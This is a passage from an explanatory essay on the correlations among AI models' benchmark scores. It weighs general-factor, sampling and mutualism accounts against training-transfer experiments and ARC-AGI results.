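Thomson's model even reproduces the pattern that persuaded Spearman. If one test uses a fraction p of the elements and another uses a fraction q, they correlate at √p × √q. Tests that use 81% and 64% of the elements correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, as they would if they correlated at 0.9 and 0.8 with one common factor.

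In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi simulated a version of the model. He invented 2,766 independent abilities, eleven tests that each used several hundred of them, and 1,000 people to take the tests. Only three abilities were used in every test. Factor analysis still found a single factor that described 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical check gave no reason to think one factor was too few. That share was unusually high, and the average over a thousand repeats of the simulation was 29%.

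Shalizi argues that we can't tell from correlations whether tests share one big cause or many small ones. He doesn't offer his model as a realistic account of thought. Its scores fit a single factor too neatly, whereas real intelligence tests fail the check for one.

For an AI model, the elements might be facts, steps in algebra, familiarity with a programming library, or the habit of answering in the requested format. A hard benchmark question needs many of these at once. Narrower tests can help show whether scores correlate because the tests share elements or because they measure a single general ability. Two tests that each use a random 5% of the elements should correlate at only 0.05, but two narrow tests of a single general ability should still correlate strongly if they have enough questions to measure it reliably.

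The 19 tasks that Kearns analysed are a rough version of this test, as each has a single format. Two tasks about looking up the properties of objects in a list correlated at 0.93, while judging whether statements about sport are plausible and working out who is lying in a logic puzzle correlated at only 0.11. Thomson's model predicts this pattern, but both of the weakly correlated tasks offer only two possible answers, so lucky guesses add noise to the scores, which would weaken the correlation under any theory.

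### The mutualism model

Skills that start out separate can also become correlated because they help one another develop. A child who reads well learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a model of human intelligence based on this idea, called mutualism. Shalizi cites it as another way to get the usual signs of a general factor when none exists.

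A much simplified version with two skills shows how strong the effect can be. Give each model independent starting strengths a in mathematics and b in coding, with the same variance, and let each skill gain half the final level of the other:

mathematics = a + 0.5 × coding

coding = b + 0.5 × mathematics

Solving the two equations gives (a + 0.5b)/0.75 for mathematics and (b + 0.5a)/0.75 for coding. Each skill now depends on both starting strengths, so the skills have a correlation of (0.5 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, even though the starting strengths are uncorrelated.

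Practice at writing code could make a model better at mathematics by teaching it to break problems into steps. Progress in coding could also lead to progress in mathematics through the company that builds the models, if income from a successful coding product paid for work on mathematics. In that second case, the two skills would not be connected within the models themselves.

Researchers could distinguish mutualism from a common ability by testing copies of models saved at intervals during training. If skills strengthen one another, correlations between them should be weak at first and grow as training continues. A common ability would produce correlations as soon as the tests could measure it. Improving one skill would raise others under either account, so the difference has limited importance for forecasts. Under mutualism, though, there would be no single underlying quantity that developers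 could find and increase directly.

### What the algebra guarantees

Thomson's model and mutualism both produce a general factor because both produce positive correlations, and positive correlations guarantee one. Shalizi derives this from the Frobenius–Perron theorem, which concerns tables whose entries are all positive. A researcher who already knows that all the correlations are positive therefore learns nothing more by finding that every benchmark contributes to the main factor with the same sign.

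The theorem doesn't determine how large the factor will be. In Shalizi's random tables, the factor's average share of the variance fell from 47% to 29% when he kept the correlations below 0.5. The shares of 75% or more in studies of AI models show that the correlations are strong, but they don't show what causes them.

Defenders of a general factor can reply that algebra doesn't guarantee positive correlations, and that some pairs of tests don't correlate. HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, correlate at just 0.04 in Krakauer's table, though few models have scores on both. Burnell and colleagues describe the correlations in the HELM data as "largely positive", with an average of 0.56, so there were exceptions even among language tasks. The strong correlations among most benchmarks are therefore a real discovery about AI models.

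The reply is weaker for human intelligence tests. Shalizi argues that psychologists accept a new test partly because it correlates with established ones, so the way tests are chosen produces the positive correlations. He illustrates this with one of his random tables, where a single factor described 56% of the variance, and 68% after he dropped the one test that fitted it poorly. People who write AI benchmarks have different incentives. They usually want a test that current models fail and that existing tests don't cover, so agreement with older benchmarks would make a new one less useful.

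So the reply refutes the claim that the general factor is purely an artefact of the method. But it isn't evidence for a shared ability over a common trend, overlapping elements or mutual support, because each of those would also make the correlations positive.

### Training data and developers' targets

Krakauer names two features of AI development with no real counterpart in human testing. Developers train their models on largely the same internet text, and they know which benchmarks their models will face.

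Common training text can't produce correlations by itself, because models that had learned the same things from the same data would have no advantage over one another. The correlations arise when some models learn more from the text than others, or when some developers collect and clean it better. A better copy of the web contains more usable pages on chemistry, law and programming, so a model trained on it will do better in all three subjects even if it learns each one separately.

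Leaked test answers could also make scores correlate, because popular benchmarks spread across the web and newer models are more likely to have been trained on the answers to all of them. Testing models on unpublished questions would expose this. Zhu mentions indirect evidence that leaks don't determine the overall order of models. In a related price index built from benchmark scores, removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. Leaks can still raise every model's scores without changing the order. For training data more broadly, a stronger check is to prepare all the models equally for a test and see whether their differences remain.

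Developers' choice of targets produces correlations as in Burnham's contingent world, where the best-funded companies lead in every skill that they all work on. This explanation can be checked with tests that no developer has a reason to target. The psychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted come close, and models that did well on standard benchmarks mostly did well on those too. That is hard to explain if models improve only at what developers work on, but such agreement is not surprising among ten models of very different strength.

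Deliberate training can also move one score without the rest. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed over 4,000 open models on a public leaderboard, separating their scores into one general factor and a specific factor for each of six benchmarks. Models set up to follow instructions in a chat format were much stronger on the specific factor for IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions, but slightly weaker on the general factor. They were also weaker on the specific factor for MuSR, which requires reasoning about short stories. The study compared existing models, which differ in many other ways, so it doesn't prove that the training caused these differences. But this pattern would be unexpected if all training improved a single ability.

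Zhu looked for a similar separation between academic tests and four benchmarks based on paid work, such as customer service and programming at a command line. The work benchmarks didn't form their own factor under the rule chosen before the analysis, but they did separate when Zhu extracted three factors, more than the rule allowed. The three factors explained 81% of the variance in hidden scores on the work benchmarks, compared with 77% for a plain average of the other scores. This improvement appeared with linear prediction methods but reversed with decision-tree methods, which fitted the data worse. Even a clear failure to separate wouldn't rule out the contingent world, because a company that invests in one kind of skill probably invests in the other.

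### Which models and tests researchers count

Large samples of models can contain much less independent evidence than their size suggests. Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on their leaderboard are fine-tuned versions, mixtures or compressed copies of a small number of original models. If 2,000 models descend from one original and 2,000 from another, and one original happens to be better at both law and mathematics, the two subjects will correlate strongly across all 4,000 models, though the sample contains only two independent cases. Including only one model from each family would reveal this. Hardy and colleagues adjusted statistically for who submitted each model and still found a strong general factor.

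The choice of benchmarks can limit what a factor analysis finds. Zhu left MMMU-Pro, the only benchmark with images, out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it, and including it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. This was reasonable, but it left the main analysis with no information about visual ability. Ilić and Gignac admit that the similarity of their twelve tests probably inflated their general factor somewhat, so they avoided calling it "artificial general intelligence".

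Some benchmarks also consist of tasks chosen because earlier models did poorly on them. The tasks that Kearns used come from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks selected because no language model had beaten the average human rater on them. Later models therefore had room to improve on every task. Scores would rise less uniformly across a collection that also included tasks on which models had stopped improving or had always done well.

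Finally, tests with different names may contain similar questions. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that MMLU and GSM8K remained correlated after accounting for a general factor, and attributed this to the science and mathematics questions in MMLU. A negative correlation also remained between HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday events, and TruthfulQA, which includes questions that invite popular misconceptions. Hardy and colleagues found that many individual questions stayed linked across benchmarks after they removed the general factor. Their models of the scores fitted well even when they assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so benchmark names are a poor guide to which questions belong together.

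Overlapping questions probably can't explain most of the agreement between subjects, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict scores on a benchmark about as well without using other benchmarks from its category. But questions in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, may still require the same careful reading or long chain of steps.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

The ADeLe Team, which developed a method for rating the demands of tasks, regards the number of factors as a poor description of what models can do. Factor analysis uses only the differences between models. If every model in the sample reads English fluently, reading English will not appear as a factor, even if every question depends on it. An ability that every model lacks will not appear either.

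The team argues that the structure of human abilities is stable enough for this not to matter much in studies of people, and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests. AI models change every few months, and researchers mostly use whatever benchmarks are available. The team thinks some studies found one factor and others found two or three mainly because they used different models and tests.

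ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", starts from the tasks instead. Its authors chose 18 abilities in advance, including attention, comprehension, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. Each has a written scale that describes how much of the ability a question demands. The method then has three steps:

1. Rate every question on all 18 scales.
2. For each model and ability, plot how often the model succeeds at each level of demand. The level at which it starts to fail indicates how much of the ability it has.
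3. Compare these levels with the demands of a new question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

Adding a new model to the sample can change the factors in a factor analysis, but it doesn't change the ratings of the questions. The ratings can also reveal hidden overlap between benchmarks. The team compared what the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with what the questions required, and gave nine of the benchmarks a validity score of 0%. A test of reasoning about dates, for example, may also depend heavily on knowledge. Such overlap is direct evidence for one part of Thomson's theory, that tests with different names depend on many of the same things.

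The team tested the predictions on 15 models, the most advanced of which was OpenAI's o1. It measured how often the method predicted a higher chance of success on a question the model answered correctly than on one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 for new questions from familiar tasks, and 0.73 to 0.85 for tasks the method had not seen. The scales date from March 2025, and the team says they need updating for the much stronger models and agents released since.

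The team also argues that it is inconsistent to credit language models with only one to three abilities while calling their performance jagged, meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others. The two descriptions are compatible, because a factor describes how models differ from one another and jaggedness is about how one model's performance varies across tasks. Suppose one model scores 90% in law and 20% on visual puzzles, and a better one scores 95% and 30%. Both are jagged, yet a single number for each model would be enough to predict which one scores higher on both tests.

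ADeLe is more useful than factor analysis for working out why a model fails a particular question, and it doesn't need a varied sample of models. But its creators chose the 18 abilities it measures, and models' levels on them may themselves be correlated. If a new model improved on all 18 scales, the ratings would show how much it had improved on each, but not whether the improvements had one cause.

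## What do training experiments show about shared ability?

Training experiments can help explain why the scores of finished models correlate, which the scores alone can't show. Researchers can train copies of one model differently, so that any later difference between the copies comes from the training, apart from chance. They can also give different models the same training, and any difference that remains comes from something the models had before.

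Researchers have run both kinds of experiment, and the results seem to conflict. When every model gets the same practice for a test, a single factor accounts for nearly all the differences in scores, which looks like Burnham's deep world. But training a model on one skill often does little for its others, which looks like the contingent world.

### Giving every model the same preparation

A model can do badly on a test because it is weak or because its training included few questions of that kind. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice science questions will probably score higher on science exams, even if none of the exam questions were in its training data. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Moritz Hardt and a colleague called this "training on the test task" in 2024 and argued that it distorts comparisons between models.

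Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove the distortion by giving every model the same practice. They used 61 open models from six families and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training questions each. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, training it a little further on that benchmark's practice questions, and then tested it on questions held back from the same benchmark. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models (61 × 24). For each one, they tried three training settings and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions, so that a poor setting was less likely to lower a model's score.

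They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Measure | Models as released | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between benchmarks (τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks (τ) | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| First component's share of variance | 70% | 86% |
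| Second component's share | 13% | 7% |
| First component's share, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

If we ignore ties, two benchmarks with a τ of 0.52 order 76% of pairs of models the same way, and two with a τ of 0.76 order 88% the same way. Equal practice therefore halved the disagreements, from 24% of pairs to 12%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The biggest outlier was NQ-Open, a test of short factual answers, whose average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

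The same 61 models appear before and after, so the increase in the first component's share of the variance can't come from choosing models with a wider range of ability. The share outside that component fell from 30% to 14%. If it reflected lasting differences between models, such as a network design that suits language better than mathematics, a modest amount of fine-tuning shouldn't have removed half of it. Uneven earlier training on the tasks would easily explain the drop. But some of what the models learned may have been only how to format answers. A model that knows a fact can lose the mark by answering with a paragraph instead of two words, and fine-tuning would fix that without adding knowledge.

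Fine-tuning might also have created the agreement, for example if some models respond better to this kind of training. Zhang and colleagues checked this with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They used ordinary text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For models not yet trained as assistants, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78, so most of the order was there before fine-tuning. The agreement was only 0.51 for models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, but such training also makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

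The experiment covers a narrow range of models and tasks. The largest model had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Almost all the benchmarks were multiple-choice, with only two requiring the model to write an answer and none requiring it to work as an agent. Zhang and colleagues also dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. This may have favoured their conclusion, because separate abilities to learn would be most visible on tasks that some models can learn and others can't. Some companies also don't make it easy to fine-tune their models, so it is hard to check whether equal practice would remove Burnham's "Claudiness".

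### Choosing training text to suit a test

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reverses this experiment by deliberately making the preparation unequal. It studies pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict general text. The researchers compared a sample of web documents with a benchmark's practice questions and trained a small program to recognise the most similar documents. They then used the program to select about a tenth of a huge web collection. In one set of runs, every model had seven billion parameters and read the same amount of text, but each model's text was selected to match a different benchmark.

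| Text selected to suit | MMLU | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 25.3 | 50.8 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| HellaSwag | 28.7 | 15.6 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| All ten benchmarks | 48.9 | 40.4 | 59.9 | 62.3 |

The choice of training text had a large effect on the scores. The model trained on text selected for HellaSwag, the test of everyday common sense, did best on HellaSwag but scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. It also answered only a third as many trivia questions correctly as the model trained on text selected for TriviaQA. The models differed only in their training text, but someone who analysed the scores without knowing this might conclude that common sense and factual knowledge trade off against each other.

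Scores on similar tests rose together. Training on text selected for ARC-Easy, a school science test, raised the MMLU score to 48.1, nearly as high as training on text selected for all ten benchmarks. Training on text selected for WinoGrande, which tests what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, left the MMLU score at 27.7 but gave the best score on Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage.

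Selecting text to suit a broad set of benchmarks also improved results on benchmarks the researchers had not targeted. The average score on the original ten was 56.0 with no selection, 60.9 with text selected for 39 other benchmarks, and 62.3 with text selected for the ten themselves. The broad selection therefore achieved almost four fifths of the gain from targeting the ten directly. Going from one target benchmark to five made no difference, but the average rose fairly steadily as the researchers added more.

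This could mean that varied text builds a general ability, or only that the 39 tests together cover most of the skills in the other ten. The reverse comparison favours the second explanation, at least partly. In longer training runs, models trained on text selected for the ten benchmarks averaged 44.2 on the other 39, while models trained on text chosen by an ordinary quality filter averaged 46.3. Even though the ten tests were varied, selecting text for them improved results on those tests at the expense of other tasks.

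### Training one skill and testing the others

Transfer is the improvement on one task that results from training on another. Most experiments on it use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers rely heavily on this method to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

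In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the domains the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other domains.

These averages are not very informative because the individual results vary so widely. One programming model gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger model from the same series gained about 25 points in both. Eight of the 18 models got worse in their own domain. The comparison therefore partly measures how well different groups trained their models, so Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment.

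Hu and colleagues made three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length. They trained one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems, another on 40,000 programming problems, and the third on 40,000 questions that required knowledge of other subjects. All other settings were the same. The mathematics copy improved by 3.13 points on mathematics and got worse by 1.81 points on everything else combined. It improved at programming but lost more on questions about medicine, law, finance and facts in tables. The programming copy also got worse on those questions. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains transfer between domains with similar patterns of reasoning and can vanish where the patterns differ.

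The copy trained on knowledge questions fits this account less well, because it got better at mathematics but worse at knowledge questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes most of what mathematics requires. They had removed practice questions that only required recalling facts, so a simpler possibility is that the remaining questions were a poor match for the tests. The "knowledge" category may also cover many unrelated skills.

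The losses also depend on the starting model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Llama 3.2 3B, it gained 6.47 points on mathematics and 1.41 points elsewhere. Mathematics improved by about five points more than other domains with both starting models, and also when they changed the training algorithm. The experiments therefore consistently show that other domains benefit much less, but it is less certain that they get worse.

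Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested more domains and larger models in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built GURU, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. In the simulation problems, the model must work out what a program will output, or what input it received, without running it. The researchers took 3,000 problems from each domain and trained separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with seven billion and 32 billion parameters.

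The model readily improved at mathematics, programming and science when it trained on other domains, but it improved meaningfully at logic, simulation and tables only when it trained on them directly. For instance, training on mathematics did not help with logic puzzles. The pattern was very similar at both model sizes, so it doesn't look like a weakness of the smaller model.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' pretraining data. Mathematics, code and science are common there, so the models may already have the skills, and almost any reinforcement learning can bring them out. Logic grids and simulation problems are rarer, so the models have to learn them. To test this, the researchers gave models many attempts at each problem. On one kind of logic puzzle, models trained with reinforcement learning solved examples that the original versions never did, which suggests they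 had learned something new. But the researchers didn't vary the pretraining data, and the six domains differ in many other ways.

Mathematics, programming and science reinforced one another, which wouldn't happen if they were completely separate skills. An article from MBZUAI, the university where several of the researchers work, therefore overstates the results when it describes reasoning as a collection of domain-specific skills instead of a single transferable ability (*What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning*, 2025).

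However, if reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing skills, transfer between mathematics and programming does not necessarily mean that the two share an ability. Training might teach a model to work longer on a problem, or to put its answer in the place that the checker reads. Either habit would raise scores in both subjects, even if the model had learned the two subjects separately.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports this interpretation. It compares training on mathematics problems, where a program checks the answer, with training on chat requests, where another model rates the reply. The models had at most eight billion parameters. Chat training improved mathematics and programming almost as much as mathematics training did. Ordinary chat requests seem unlikely to teach much mathematics, so the models probably knew it already. But training with an answer-checking program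 soon stopped helping with open-ended requests, whatever prompts the researchers used.

### Separate training, mixing and merging

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) allows a more exact comparison of transfer between skills. It starts with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already trained on 14 million worked examples. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train five copies, each in a different domain, and a sixth copy on all five domains together. The table shows the change in score from the starting model, in points, on one benchmark from each domain.

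| Training domain | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) | IFBench (instructions) | BFCL v3 (software tools) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +21.6 | +3.7 | +15.8 | +1.7 | +0.3 |
| Programming | +5.6 | +9.1 | +3.9 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Science | +8.7 | +1.7 | +11.1 | +1.7 | −0.5 |
| Following instructions | +11.8 | +4.9 | +6.9 | +21.1 | +0.5 |
| Using tools | +1.6 | +7.0 | +3.4 | +2.4 | +9.1 |
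| All five together | +25.2 | +7.3 | +10.9 | +22.8 | +10.7 |

The five single-domain copies gained an average of 14.4 points on the test that matched their training and 4.1 points on the other four. Training in mathematics, programming or science raised scores in the other two by an average of 6.6 points, but training in any other domain raised scores for following instructions and using tools by an average of only one point.

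Mathematics training improved the science score more than science training did. The researchers suggest that the science benchmark depends more on logic and calculation than on scientific knowledge.

Some of these numbers are less reliable than others. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a few lucky answers can move the score by several points. Tool training raised LiveCodeBench v5 by 7.0 points but a later edition by only 2.3.

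Training on everything together caused little interference. The mixed copy did about as well as a model the researchers made by combining the five specialists, and it needed 58% of the computing time. On the tool benchmark, the mixed copy beat the tool specialist by 1.6 points and the combined model beat it by 2.2. The researchers infer that other skills start to help with tools once the model has had some practice using them. That is plausible, but the evidence is a small difference on one benchmark.

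In this experiment, the improvements in instruction following and tool use came almost entirely from training in those domains. A developer can therefore improve a model at everything by training it on everything, as in the contingent world.

### Transfer in agent tasks

Transfer seems even weaker when agents, which have to act over many steps, train in a single environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained copies of models with three billion and seven billion parameters, each in one of five simulated environments, and tested every copy in all five. The environments were a shopping website, a search engine, a household, a crafting game and a grid world.

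Success in the training environment rose by an average of 46 points, with gains ranging from 15 to 79. In the other four environments, it rose by about three points. Some copies got worse outside their training environment. For example, after training in the grid world, the larger model's score on the shopping website fell from 28.6% to 10.3%.

Within an environment, by contrast, the models generalised very well. When the larger model trained only on the easy shopping tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. It had learned how the shopping site worked rather than just memorising solutions, and that knowledge helped with every task there but was nearly useless in a simulated kitchen. Xi and colleagues also report that models trained in several environments, one after another or mixed together, performed well across them with little forgetting.

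*Rufus-Air* (2026) reports broader transfer after more varied training. Its training stage for general tool use included about 2,000 tasks selected from a collection that spans a thousand artificial environments, each with its own database and set of tools. This stage raised scores by 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas, a separate test of tool use, and by 9.8 points on Tau2-Retail, which simulates customer service for a shop. Scores for mathematics, science, programming and following instructions held steady or rose modestly.

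The training did transfer to tasks outside the training set, but those tasks were fairly similar to the training tasks. Both the training tasks and MCP-Atlas connect models to software through the Model Context Protocol. The large improvements were in tool use, as we would expect if tool use is a broad skill but not a part of every skill.

In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), models learned to investigate artificial systems with hidden rules, and their gains also depended on how similar new tasks were to the training tasks. On the researchers' scale, models gained 0.56 on unseen problems from the training families and 0.63 on new families of optimisation problems. The gains fell to 0.24 and 0.16 on families that required a different kind of decision or limited how much the model could investigate. The training also raised scores on an outside test of tool use by 2.84 points.

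Researchers have begun to measure transfer and plan training around it. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) reports that the amount of transfer varies sharply with the training domain, and proposes choosing what to train on next partly by how much it would help the other domains. The method estimates this by comparing the changes that different domains would make to the model's parameters.

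### One capacity to learn, many skills to train

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for every benchmark and tested each copy only on its own benchmark. They did not test whether the copy trained on mathematics had improved at medicine, for example, so their results could have been the same even if there had been no transfer.

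A small example shows how. Suppose a model's score on a task is its general capacity multiplied by its preparation for that task, where 1 is full preparation. Model A has a capacity of 80 and model B has 60. A has prepared fully for mathematics but only half for law, and B the reverse:

| Model | Mathematics, as released | Law, as released | Mathematics, fully prepared | Law, fully prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
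| A | 80 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

As released, one model scores lower in law and the other in mathematics, and each outscores the other on one test. After full preparation, A scores higher on both tests, and a single number per model is enough to reproduce every score. But preparing A for law did not improve its mathematics. Each skill in this example still needs its own training, even though the models have one general capacity.

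This account is too strict in predicting no transfer, because the five-domain experiment found substantial transfer among mathematics, programming and science. Preparation for some tasks must therefore overlap. The preparations would then form clusters, with those for mathematics and programming close together and those for logic puzzles or household simulations further away.

The account also claims that models have a single shared capacity, and testing that claim requires larger models and more varied tests. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 16 models with between four billion and a trillion parameters, before any training as assistants. For each question, they showed the model a good answer and a flawed one and checked whether it could identify the better one. The questions covered medicine, law and finance, complicated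 instructions, and creative writing. In each domain, accuracy on this test correlated above 0.9 with the models' scores on an ordinary benchmark after assistant training.

The accuracies that Li and colleagues report are also closely related across the four domains, with six pairwise correlations that range from 0.80 to 0.94 and average 0.88. These correlations imply that the first principal component would account for at least 91% of the variance. This is consistent with a single capacity, although the wide range of model sizes also raises the correlations.

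The top models still had somewhat different strengths. DeepSeek-V3.1 was best at medicine and following instructions, but Kimi-K2 beat it at creative writing by 80.1% to 73.1%, and GLM-4.5 beat it at law and finance by 72.0% to 64.6%. The models had not been trained equally, so it is unclear whether more training would remove these differences.

Li and colleagues prepared three models equally, then gave them the same reinforcement learning on medical questions. The models finished in the same order as their earlier accuracies, with the newer Qwen3-4B ahead of the larger Qwen2.5-7B. The capacity therefore depends on more than size, though three models are weak evidence.

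The agent experiments give less support to the idea of shared ability. Before training, the larger of Xi and colleagues' two models led by an average of 11.7 points across the five environments. After each model had trained in the environment where it was tested, the average lead fell to 2.5 points, and the smaller model was slightly ahead on the shopping website. Some scores were above 90%, which left little room for a lead. Even so, the larger model's general advantage mattered much less once both models had trained on the task.

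The common factor could also be how much a model learned in pretraining, rather than its capacity to learn. Fine-tuning on a few thousand medical questions can't teach a model much medicine, so its score afterwards mostly reflects what it had already learned. Some models may have learned more about every subject because they were trained on more or better text. This would explain the results of equal practice even if those models were no better at learning new skills.

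The models whose pretraining text suited different benchmarks offer a way to test whether capacity or prior knowledge matters more after practice on a test. They are the same size and were trained on the same amount of text, so a simple theory of capacity predicts that their scores should be close after equal practice. If prior knowledge matters more, the model trained on text suited to TriviaQA should stay well ahead of the HellaSwag model on trivia. It probably would, because a short set of practice questions can't supply all the facts missing from the HellaSwag model's pretraining text.

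## Does ability carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

None of these training experiments shows how a model would do on a task that nothing in its training had prepared it for. If one ability governs performance on all tasks, the models that lead on ordinary benchmarks should lead on such a task too. In his analysis for Epoch AI, Burnham proposes checking this with a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data. If scores on it correlated closely with his general-capability component, that would be evidence for the deep world.

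Burnham thinks it is hard to judge how well ability carries over, because outsiders don't know what companies put in their training data and so can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. He also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models fail attract more attention. Suppose researchers write twenty tests of unusual tasks, models do well on fifteen, and only the other five become famous. Anyone who judges by those five will conclude that ability hardly carries over.

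### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The AI researcher François Chollet has worked on tests of this kind since 2019, when he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than by how well it performs particular tasks. If two systems become equally good at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first has learned far more efficiently.

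Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks try to measure this efficiency. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run them, recounts their history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In ARC-AGI-1 (2019), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search. Language models made little progress until OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering.

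ARC-AGI-2 (2025) kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but used more complicated rules. People take about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the original. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that scores fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3 on the new version for every type of AI system. That gap has since nearly closed, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

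However, high scores on these two benchmarks may no longer show efficient learning. A program can check the answers, so a developer can repeatedly have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the correct solutions. After millions of such puzzles, few of the real ones would be new to the model. The foundation believes something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When the foundation gave Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles as grids of numbers, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code.

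This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC puzzles in training, but the public puzzles have been online for years, so it doesn't show that Google trained the model on millions of imitations. The episode also illustrates Burnham's first difficulty, since the foundation found out only because the model happened to name the colours.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by experimenting and then win a series of increasingly hard levels. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid games that resembled existing video games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game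 for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. It published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones private.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the model takes compared with a typical successful person:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. A model gets no credit for unfinished levels, and later levels count for more. The official test stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a person typically needs. A model that finished every level right at that limit would still score about 4%, so a score below 1% means the model failed to finish most levels.

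At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. All these scores come from private games and a deliberately bare setup, now called the Standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes.

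Astra also scored 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. This one preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
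| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mistake and notes that TNW's own launch coverage had made it too.

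Even that figure is the highest score from six settings. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a disclaimer in OpenAI's launch announcement that its scores are the highest achieved at any effort level. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that rerunning tests under different conditions makes for better marketing. Picking the best setting adds at most about three points to the Provider Adapter score, but the Standard score depends heavily on the effort level.

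*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, GPT-6.2 had scored 100% with a provider adapter. With that adapter, the benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models from better ones.

### Explanations for the rise

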